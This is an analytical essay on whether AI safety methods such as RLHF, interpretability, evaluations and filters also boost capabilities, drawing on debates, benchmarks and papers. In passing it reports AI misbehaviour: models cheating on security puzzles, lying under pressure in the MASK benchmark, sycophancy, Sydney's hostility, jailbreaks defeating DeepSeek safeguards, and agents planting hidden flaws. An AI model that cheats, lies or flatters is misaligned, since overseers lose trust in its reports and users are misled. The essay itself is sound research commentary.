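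Typical answers may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter guessed that RLHF does less to improve a model's good answers than to prevent bad ones, and that fear of bad answers largely decides whether a company releases a product. Another said how much bad answers matter depends on the use, because when they asked ChatGPT for five answers and kept the best, the worst one hardly mattered.

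RLHF was also just one of several differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI says it first trained ChatGPT on conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, then used RLHF. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was considerably more capable than GPT-3. Anyone could talk to ChatGPT for free on a web page, whereas OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at software developers.

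Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's impact to this last change. Language models had become much better than the public realised, and ChatGPT let people find out. OpenAI's staff underestimated the demand. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. The surprise is consistent with Christiano's explanation, but also with RLHF having made the model more appealing than the staff realised.

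Christiano expected that people would have noticed AI without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, so he wanted to measure how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT attracted an extra $10 billion of investment a year, and GPT-4 would have attracted the same amount without it, ChatGPT added only about $3 billion. However, GPT-4 might have caused less excitement if OpenAI had offered it only to developers.

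The best later evidence comes from John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT. In May 2024 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models through its public service. Schulman said an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers, because a model has trouble learning to imitate answers it might not be capable of producing. The outsider would have needed to have people edit the model's own answers, train the model on the edited versions, and repeat this several times. Schulman thought this could have got "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial", and he said it looked a bit more like reinforcement learning.

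This supports Christiano's view that OpenAI could have made something like ChatGPT without full RLHF. It also suggests that plain imitation of human-written answers would have been noticeably worse. Schulman added that OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT. He said that model would also have come fairly close to ChatGPT if given a chat interface, although it was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

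Later comments also help separate commercial value from problem-solving ability. In the same interview, Schulman said that GPT-4's Elo score had risen by about 100 points since its release, mostly because of better training after the initial text-prediction stage. That training includes RLHF, but also better data and repeated rounds of collecting it. Elo scores are based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what raters tend to like, not whether an answer solves the problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). If Karpathy is right, RLHF may have sped up AI mainly by making models easier to sell, the route that worried Habryka.

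### Bing's Sydney chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users learned that its code name was Sydney, and that it often repeated itself and could turn hostile in long conversations. Habryka saw Sydney as new evidence about how much RLHF mattered. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft hurriedly fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Microsoft had spent months on the next best method and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

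Gwern inferred Sydney's training from its behaviour, the short time Microsoft had, and public statements by Microsoft staff that did not mention reinforcement learning. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, but this did not establish how Microsoft had trained the model. In March 2023 a Microsoft manager described an update that included models trained with RLHF. That fits Habryka's prediction, although Microsoft may have been using some RLHF already.

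Even if Gwern was right, Sydney was a poor test of supervised learning. One reply to Habryka pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those models had full RLHF training. This suggests that Microsoft did the supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that more supervised training would not fix the problem. Sydney could also search the web, so it could find and repeat text that users published about it.

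Schulman's interview gives another reason for caution. OpenAI made its first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 with the same methods as its instruction-following models, which were its main reinforcement learning project at the time. These versions were sometimes very good but also gave some "pretty unhinged outputs", so a model could behave somewhat like Sydney even after OpenAI's own training.

The product also survived its early failures. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, wrote that OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft before the launch. He wrote that Microsoft limited the length of conversations soon after the launch, then slowly relaxed the limit as it refined the model. Sydney is better evidence that a rushed chatbot can embarrass a large company than that only RLHF could have prevented the embarrassment.

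### Would someone else have built RLHF?

Habryka pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process except Anthropic, which he did not count because of its overlap with OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind would not be an independent example either, because some of RLHF's inventors worked there. Habryka said that RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano would have been more convincing.

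There is a little evidence that others were exploring similar ideas independently. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher outside OpenAI mentioned former labmates who had used a similar set-up. The same researcher told people interested only in capabilities to pay attention to InstructGPT, so OpenAI's results also gave those already exploring such ideas a new reason to continue.

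Christiano's main example was Schulman, who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Schulman later confirmed on the podcast that GPT-3 had prompted the change. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

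Habryka also recalled that, before ChatGPT, defenders of RLHF had claimed it couldn't be an important barrier to selling language models, because people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. He warned that he might have the details wrong. If commercial labs were overlooking a valuable method, we can be less confident that they would soon have built it themselves. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually.

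Another commenter argued that Christiano's work seemed to have done no good whether or not this expectation was right. On this argument, the work made no difference to safety if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and it did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have.

Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also rejected the second half of the dilemma, arguing that even if nobody else would have built RLHF, one would still have to weigh the harm from faster progress against the benefits for safety.

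But if getting RLHF a year early matters for safety, the harm from its commercial effects arriving a year early matters too. Christiano's case depends on the benefits arriving before the harm, and he did suggest something like this. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, which let them start on the next problems. He thought companies would have developed the method anyway by the time they needed it. He also thought it was good to steer them towards a method that was cleaner than the alternatives and more flexible, because developers could change what they were rewarding.

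Christiano conceded that the early start had been worth less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have worked on other things in the meantime and waited for someone else to build RLHF. He found this the most convincing argument that his work had made little difference.

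### Does holding back a method cause a bigger jump later?

Christiano also argued that even a successful delay might not be worth much. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, so investment would grow slowly at first, then suddenly once they realised their mistake. Researchers call this build-up of unused potential an overhang. Christiano said he would much prefer the first transformative AI system to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company already spending $10 billion on a training run will find it harder to increase its spending tenfold quickly.

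Christiano also expected most useful safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Suppose that withholding RLHF delays progress by four weeks now, but later investment makes up three of them. Powerful AI then arrives one week later than it otherwise would, and the world gains four early weeks but loses three late ones. If a late week is worth more than about 1.3 early weeks for safety, the delay does harm. Christiano thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

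ChatGPT's reception supports part of this. Language models had improved for more than two years without much public attention, and then investment rose quickly. But nobody knows how much of a delay later investment would make up, or how much more useful the later weeks are. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes both the overhang argument and the claim that others would soon do the same work. It argues that the downsides of advancing capabilities are much greater than they appear, and that a merely plausible argument doesn't justify it.

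The overhang argument is also hard to combine with Christiano's claim that RLHF made little difference. If imitation learning worked nearly as well, companies would have got nearly the same performance without RLHF, so withholding it would have left very little overhang. The argument can be a reason to think a large speed-up did less harm, but it adds little if the speed-up was small.

### Effects beyond timelines

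Habryka's biggest worry about ChatGPT, besides shorter timelines, was that it had drawn more companies into the race. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AGI labs, and that their heavy investment in AI would make it harder for governments to regulate. Another commenter thought it might make regulation easier, because large companies often support rules that cost their smaller competitors more. An estimate of how many weeks RLHF sped up AI development doesn't account for either possibility.

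The estimates also leave out how much RLHF helped companies build later models that reason at length. Developers may have reused software and skills from RLHF, even though they train the newer models largely with automated checks.

Finally, Christiano and Habryka were arguing about whether researchers should have developed RLHF, not whether OpenAI should have published it. Most of the effect Habryka described came from a product that OpenAI built with its own method. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT but kept its RLHF papers secret, Google would still have had a strong reason to hurry, although developers without former OpenAI staff would have found the method harder to copy.

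## Which safety techniques also add capability, and how can one tell?

Christiano and Habryka could only guess at RLHF's effect because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it. A lab with a new safety method can test the method's effect by training one model with it and one without, then taking the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, one of safety and one of general ability.

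### Two measurements and a questionnaire

The first measurement is how much the method improves a safety goal, such as detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. The second is how much it changes an ordinary measure of ability, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika want a method to improve safety by more than general progress in models would have. Image classifiers, for example, tend to get better at detecting unfamiliar images as they get more accurate on familiar ones, so a method that improves both may add nothing beyond that trend.

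Suppose a lab's new honesty method adds 12 points on a test of honesty and 4 points on general tests, and that models typically gain two points of honesty for each point of general ability. The gain in general ability would explain 8 of the 12 points, and the other 4 are the method's own contribution to safety. The method therefore counts as a safety advance, but a rival that received it would also gain 4 points of general ability.

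Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". The ratio alone is a poor guide to sharing, so a lab needs to know both the change in safety and the change in capability. A method that adds 3 points of honesty and 1 of capability has the same ratio as one that adds 12 and 4, and the ratio means little when a method leaves capability unchanged or reduces it.

They also wrote a 15-item questionnaire for authors to attach to their papers. In one item, authors describe a way the work could speed up general capabilities. Others are boxes to tick if the work helps with abilities such as planning, efficiency or following clear instructions. In a completed example for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, the researchers admit that they modified a widely used software library to make GPT-2 produce text faster, because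 their experiments would otherwise have taken too long. The spillover is small, but comparing test scores would not have revealed it, because it came from the tools and not from the safety method.

Authors may still miss the more important effects. "Representation Engineering" (2023) includes answers to the same questionnaire. Its technique compares a model's internal activity when it plays an honest person and a dishonest one, finds the pattern that separates the two, and strengthens that pattern to make the model more honest. The authors judged that this would not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed and the technique only nudges its behaviour. The possible harm they described was that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder.

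A model can become more useful without any change to its weights, as models did when people told them to "think step by step". The developers' judgement is reasonable because the technique adds no knowledge, but without test results, this reason doesn't settle whether the technique adds capability.

### One capability score for many models

Many researchers report only the safety result. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models score well on popular safety tests simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

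The researchers started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models as widely as possible. Model $i$ gets the capability score

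$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the test's weight. If all the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. The scores the paper lists range from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

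The researchers next gave the same models a range of safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer. For each test they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

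For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
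| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
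| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For the 21 models whose training compute the researchers could estimate, the correlations with compute were mostly similar.

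One possible reason for the differences is that ETHICS tests knowledge, while the sycophancy test measures behaviour. A model that knows more will find it easier to say which action is wrong, but knowing more doesn't stop it flattering the user. Ren and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, since they found such intuitions unreliable. For example, resistance to the typos, misleading sentences and other changes that AdvGLUE makes to a language test had a correlation of 65.5% with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, had a negative correlation, although the two kinds of resistance sound similar.

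The smaller correlations deserve little weight. If the 26 models were unrelated, chance alone would produce correlations between about -39% and 39% in 95% of cases. Several of the models came from the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

### What the correlations leave out

If a technique raises the safety score of all five models in the earlier example by 10 points and leaves capability alone, the models stay in the same order and the correlation is still 80%. It is also 80% if the technique raises every model's capability by 10 points too, so the correlation can't be used to tell whether a technique causes spillover, or how much.

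A high correlation therefore means that a developer can probably improve its score on the test by building a more capable model, though there may be other ways to improve it. A low or negative correlation doesn't guarantee that techniques for improving the score add no capability. For example, more capable models were more sycophantic, but a method that stops a model from agreeing with users' mistakes might well make it better at checking its own reasoning.

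Ren and colleagues show the difference with the Brier score, a common measure of calibration. It is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores better, at 0.0925, because it is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of its calibration part had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score may still work well for comparing two calibration techniques on a single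 model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

To measure a technique's capability spillover, a lab would start with two copies of the same model. It would apply the technique to one and give the other the same amount of ordinary training, since extra training can improve a model whatever its purpose. It would then run both copies on safety tests and on general tests that nobody had used to tune the technique. The lab would repeat the experiment several times because training involves chance. It would also try more than one model size, since RLHF lowered the test scores of Anthropic's small models but raised some scores for its large ones.

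The direct spillover is the difference between the copies' general scores. To estimate what a particular rival would gain, evaluators should give the second copy that rival's existing training instead of a generic substitute. A rival whose model already follows instructions well may gain almost nothing from a method that adds a lot to a model that follows them less well.

Such a comparison needs a safety test that measures the right thing. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides one for honesty. The test first puts a model under pressure to say something false, for example about the US poverty rate in 2020. It then asks about the same fact several times without pressure, to find out what the model believes. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is correct. Across 27 models, training compute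 had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. Part of that gap could come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that scaling alone makes models more honest.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used MASK to test a single model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Without steering, the model was honest 53.6% of the time. Three methods that adjust its internal activity, much as representation engineering does, raised this to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The underlying model was the same throughout, so greater size or knowledge can't explain the gain. The same comparison on tests of coding, reasoning and knowledge would measure any capability spillover.

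### How well the results have held up

The largest follow-up supports much of *Safetywashing*. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with results on capability tests than with results on other tests with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models did worse. The main findings were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

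Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, can also reflect a model's ability. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it is bad at reading. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than it tracked scores on other bias tests. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

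They also found that a test's scoring method affects the rankings. Tests scored by an AI judge resembled one another more than tests of the same property did. Some of the links between safety and capability may therefore come mostly from shared test formats, such as multiple choice.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. The study covers AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In the first seven models, recognising harmless behaviour seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Removing one company's models from the full group gave a correlation between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the company.

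The choice of score mattered too. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have had a better official score than five of the 21 real models. A lab that measures spillover with one test could get a very different answer depending on which test it picks, so it should use several and choose them before seeing the results.

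### Preference training and AI feedback

The way each kind of safety technique works also gives some idea, before anyone runs an experiment, of what a rival could reuse. RLHF has the best-documented spillover. A rival that receives a whole RLHF system gets software, comparison data and a reward model, all of which help it train models towards whatever its raters like.

AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons, may spill over more widely. A developer that can ask a model which of two answers is less harmful can also ask which of two programs has fewer bugs, and each comparison takes only computing time. AI judges also tend to give more capable models higher scores. MT-Bench uses an AI judge to approximate human preferences, and its scores tracked capability more closely than users' votes in Chatbot Arena did.

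A lab could, however, share parts of such a system without sharing the software that turns judgements into training, which is useful for nearly everything. A list of principles about dangerous requests, or a set of answers that testers marked as harmful, gives a rival little help with writing code. The rival would need to already have a way to use them.

### Supervising work that people can't judge

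Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. One approach is to have AI systems debate each other, and another is to have one system point out flaws in another's work. If these methods help people judge work on hard problems more accurately, a developer can use those judgements both to find a system's mistakes and to train it to solve harder problems.

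Ren and colleagues are especially critical of scalable oversight research. They found that two of its standard tests, GPQA and QuALITY, mostly measure capability. They also write that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, often to improve its mathematics, which is a documented case of an idea from oversight research being used to increase capability.

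The use of GPQA has changed in a similar way. Its designers wanted questions so hard that experts would need help to supervise an AI system's answers. Developers and researchers now use it as an ordinary measure of ability, and Wang and colleagues made it half of their capability score. A good test helps developers add capability indirectly, by letting them see which changes improve a model.

Still, evidence about the tests doesn't show that every oversight method adds capability. Some of this research tries to catch an AI system that can produce the right answer but withholds it, for example by planting a subtle flaw in a program. A suitable test would include deliberate sabotage, and how well people caught the sabotage might have little to do with the model's skill at science questions. A method that only flags suspicious work would also help a rival less than one that supplies a corrected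 answer, although a developer could reward a model for avoiding the flags.

### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability, by contrast, could have little measurable effect on any model today but a large effect if someone uses the insight to design a better one. The usual example begins with Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it.

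In December 2022, researchers outside Anthropic introduced H3, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer compares each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for that step. H3 replaces most of these comparisons with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and needs much less computation on long passages. Earlier state space models had trouble with recall, such as giving the number paired with a particular letter in a list they had been shown. The H3 researchers used the work on induction heads to sketch how a small transformer solves this problem, and designed H3 to do something similar. The paper introducing Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also credited interpretability research.

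The April 2023 LessWrong discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* revealed a sharp disagreement about publishing this research, which tries to work out the actual steps of a network's computation. One side argued that publishing obviously helps because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a paper that greatly speeds up the small field and barely affects the large one improves the balance. This side also argued that people who aren't trying to make training more efficient are unlikely to do it by accident, since many others are trying hard and finding it difficult.

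A critic replied that interpretability had caused little spillover only because it didn't work well yet. The critic thought serious progress on alignment needs tools that could, for example, explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, so clearly that a programmer could write its method for choosing moves by hand, without a neural network. Anyone with that level of understanding could also build better systems, the critic argued, so interpretability's usefulness for alignment and for capability would grow roughly in proportion. If that is right, the low spillover so far is weak evidence about how much spillover the most important research would cause.

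Two other commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team is under pressure to produce insights that help the rest of the company. One thought it must feel some pressure, while the other thought the team probably chose its own research directions almost freely. They also disagreed about whether engineers learn much from interpretability research. One offered a bet at two to one that a survey of good machine learning engineers would put at least one piece by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, among the ten most useful things to read. The other doubted it, because engineers mostly need to know how to debug programs and use software libraries.

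The most practical argument for openness is that interpretability is a set of tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, which can't happen in secret. One commenter quoted a writer who would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier within five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. The writer concedes some spillover but thinks the safety benefit is worth it. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* also supports interpretability research, but argues there can be good reasons to keep some of it private.

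In October 2024, a commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* wrote that nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The commenter also warned against treating a paper that introduces a technique as good evidence that the technique works. The claim about capabilities has since become less clear, because Mamba, a later state space model whose design builds on H3, is now part of commercial language models such as IBM's Granite 4. But the link between induction heads and Mamba is indirect. The researchers who built H3 were already working on state space models, and they might have found the recall problem without Anthropic's paper. The example shows that interpretability can inspire new architectures, but it doesn't show how much sooner they arrived as a result.

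The risk of capability spillover probably varies within interpretability research. A detector that picks up signs of deception in one model's internal activity is little help to someone designing a new model architecture, while a general account of how transformers store and retrieve information is much more useful. A lab could therefore set different sharing rules for the two.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

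An evaluation doesn't change the model, so it adds no capability directly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm from tests of whether it tends to behave in ways that would. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes cyberattacks and weapons design, but also planning over long periods and building new AI systems, two capabilities that developers very much want. A careful test of whether a model can do AI research therefore also lets a rival measure its progress towards automating its own research.

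Shevlane and colleagues caution that work on these evaluations could do unintended harm. The risk depends on which part of an evaluation a lab shares. Another developer can train on a dataset of hard questions with expert answers, and if the subject is virology, doing so makes its model more dangerous, perhaps unintentionally.

The largest capability spillover is likely to come from methods for drawing out a model's best performance. Most of the prompts, tools and extra training that help testers find a dangerous ability work equally well on harmless tasks. A lab that tells a rival how it got a model to complete a long hacking exercise has probably also told the rival how to improve a coding assistant.

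Sharing results reveals less than sharing methods, but it can still do harm. If a lab reports that its model can find a certain kind of software flaw, rivals learn that the goal is achievable and may invest in it, while criminals learn which model to try. The lab can reduce this risk by reporting that a model passed a threshold without describing the successful attempts, although this leaves outsiders with less evidence to check the claim.

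Sharing a test can also make it less reliable, because a developer that has the questions can train its model to pass even if the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't change. Shevlane and colleagues say that developers should fix the underlying problem instead of superficially improving a model's score. The MASK researchers released 1,000 of their examples and held back 500 to check whether a model had learned the public ones. Tests of behaviour such as MASK seem safer to share than tests of dangerous skills, since a rival that trains on MASK is at least training its model towards honesty.

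### Misuse filters and removing hazardous knowledge

A misuse filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can't make the main model more knowledgeable, and it makes the product less useful whenever it blocks something harmless. Desai and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in models' own refusals, where models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A rival could reuse the filter and its training examples, but the benefit to its business would mostly be indirect, in that a company that trusts its filter may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

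Measuring a filter's effect also requires holding the model fixed. AgentHarm, a test that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks, gives a model a higher safety score the less of each task it completes. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared on it, and was one of the weakest on science questions. It may have refused often, but a model also scores well if it attempts the harmful tasks and fails.

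Developers can also train the model itself to withstand attacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss adversarial training, which shows a model inputs designed to fool it. For image classifiers, this considerably raised the cost of training and lowered accuracy on normal images, so most real-world systems did not use it in 2022. But it had improved the overall performance of some language models. Because the same technique can make one kind of model worse and another more capable, a lab should test it on the kind its rival builds.

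Removing hazardous knowledge, often called unlearning, probably adds the least to a rival's capabilities. Researchers retrain or edit a model so that it can no longer answer questions about, say, making a pathogen more infectious. They often measure success with the WMDP benchmark, which covers biological, chemical and computer security. *Safetywashing* reports strong negative correlations between general capability and safety scores in all three subjects, because more capable models know more of this material. A method that removes it makes the model less capable in those subjects and may damage related harmless knowledge. The main danger in sharing comes from the accompanying data, because a detailed collection of what a model should forget would also help someone teach a model that material.

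## When does sharing make every developer safer?

A lab can test what a technique does to its own model, but the benefit of sharing it depends on what a rival does with it. The rival has to notice the technique, get it working on its own model and decide it is worth using. It then has to apply the technique everywhere it matters, and not cancel out the safety benefit by taking bigger risks.

Suppose a lab publishes a way to stop AI agents from cheating, meaning getting a good score without doing the task. The method makes the agents a little slower. Say there is a 90% chance that a particular rival notices the paper, a 70% chance that it then gets the method working, a 50% chance that it decides to pay for it, and a 60% chance that it applies it fully. The chance of all four is

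$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.189$$

or about 19%. If better publicity made the rival certain to notice, the figure would rise only to 21%. If a cheaper version of the method raised the chance of the rival paying for it to 80%, the figure would rise to 30%. The numbers are invented, but once rivals are reading a lab's papers, the lab may do more good by making its methods cheaper than by publicising them.

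### Where adoption fails

Noticing shared work is probably the easiest step, because AI companies read one another's papers, but they can still fail to act on public information. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, almost every time they tried, and one public jailbreak that worked dated from the model's predecessor.

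Getting a method to work can be hard even when copying it takes no skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether telling models not to cheat would stop them. It gave 22 models 23 computer-security puzzles, with three versions of the prompt, and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning in the prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviours and said that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but the warnings made four of the models cheat more. A developer that copied the instruction without testing it could therefore end up with a model that cheats more.

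The same experiment shows how even a free method can put the developer using it at a disadvantage. Without the warning, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A developer that stopped its model from cheating might have to advertise the lower score, or a slightly higher one if the model then solved some of the puzzles it would have cheated on. Its competitors could keep advertising scores that included cheating.

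A developer may also apply a method to some uses of a model and not others. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and people who defend software also build such attacks, so Z.ai may have allowed this deliberately. Either way, someone who knew only that GLM-5.2 refuses hacking questions would misjudge what it will do.

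### Who pays for safety and who benefits

Rivals will adopt an alignment method without persuasion if it improves their products, but sharing such a method causes more capability spillover than sharing one that only adds expense. This is a problem for a lab that wants to make every developer safer without speeding any of them up, because rivals have the least reason to adopt the methods that cause the least spillover.

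Economics can help predict which methods will spread. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers can leave after the first kind, so the company faces market pressure as well as the threat of lawsuits. For example, a developer loses a customer when its AI agent deletes that customer's files, but if its model helps someone make a dangerous virus, its paying customers may never be affected.

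On this reasoning, methods that protect customers should spread fairly well, but those that protect everybody else will need other support. Trout suggests that insurers could provide it by refusing to cover developers that don't follow certain practices. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but does not claim that the market will solve the problem unaided, and concludes that governments would probably have to require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes.

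Trout also argues that companies do too little safety research because they pay for it up front while much of the benefit goes to others. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did. This gives a company a selfish reason to share safety methods with its rivals. The rivals have less reason to use them, since each would prefer that others pay to protect the industry's reputation.

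The conflict between adoption and spillover is weaker for some methods than for others. Customers want an agent that does the job they gave it, so they have a reason to pay for one that doesn't cheat, even if it is no better at the job. The news site CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that how often a model cheated was unrelated to how capable it was. AISI's researchers suspected that training and alignment techniques were responsible. If they are right, a rival could copy a method that reduces cheating without gaining much capability from it. Methods that help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones are attractive for a similar reason, because users find a needless refusal as annoying as a model that can't answer.

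### What developers have taken from their rivals

RLHF spread quickly among developers, and training with AI feedback has spread in a similar way. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method for training models to be harmless by having a model judge answers against written principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had used the approach for requests where no program could check the answer, with the model's own votes on answers serving as the reward.

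DeepSeek liked the method mostly for benefits other than harmlessness, which helps explain why a rival would copy it. The company reported much better results in subjective evaluations and described this kind of feedback as a way for models to improve themselves. It also tested the model's judgement on RewardBench, which measures how well a model can tell good answers from bad ones. Taking the majority of six votes, instead of a single judgement, raised the score by 2.5 points on safety and 4.9 points on reasoning.

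As with RLHF, the developer chooses what to reward, so Anthropic's paper gave DeepSeek a way to instil values without giving it Anthropic's values.

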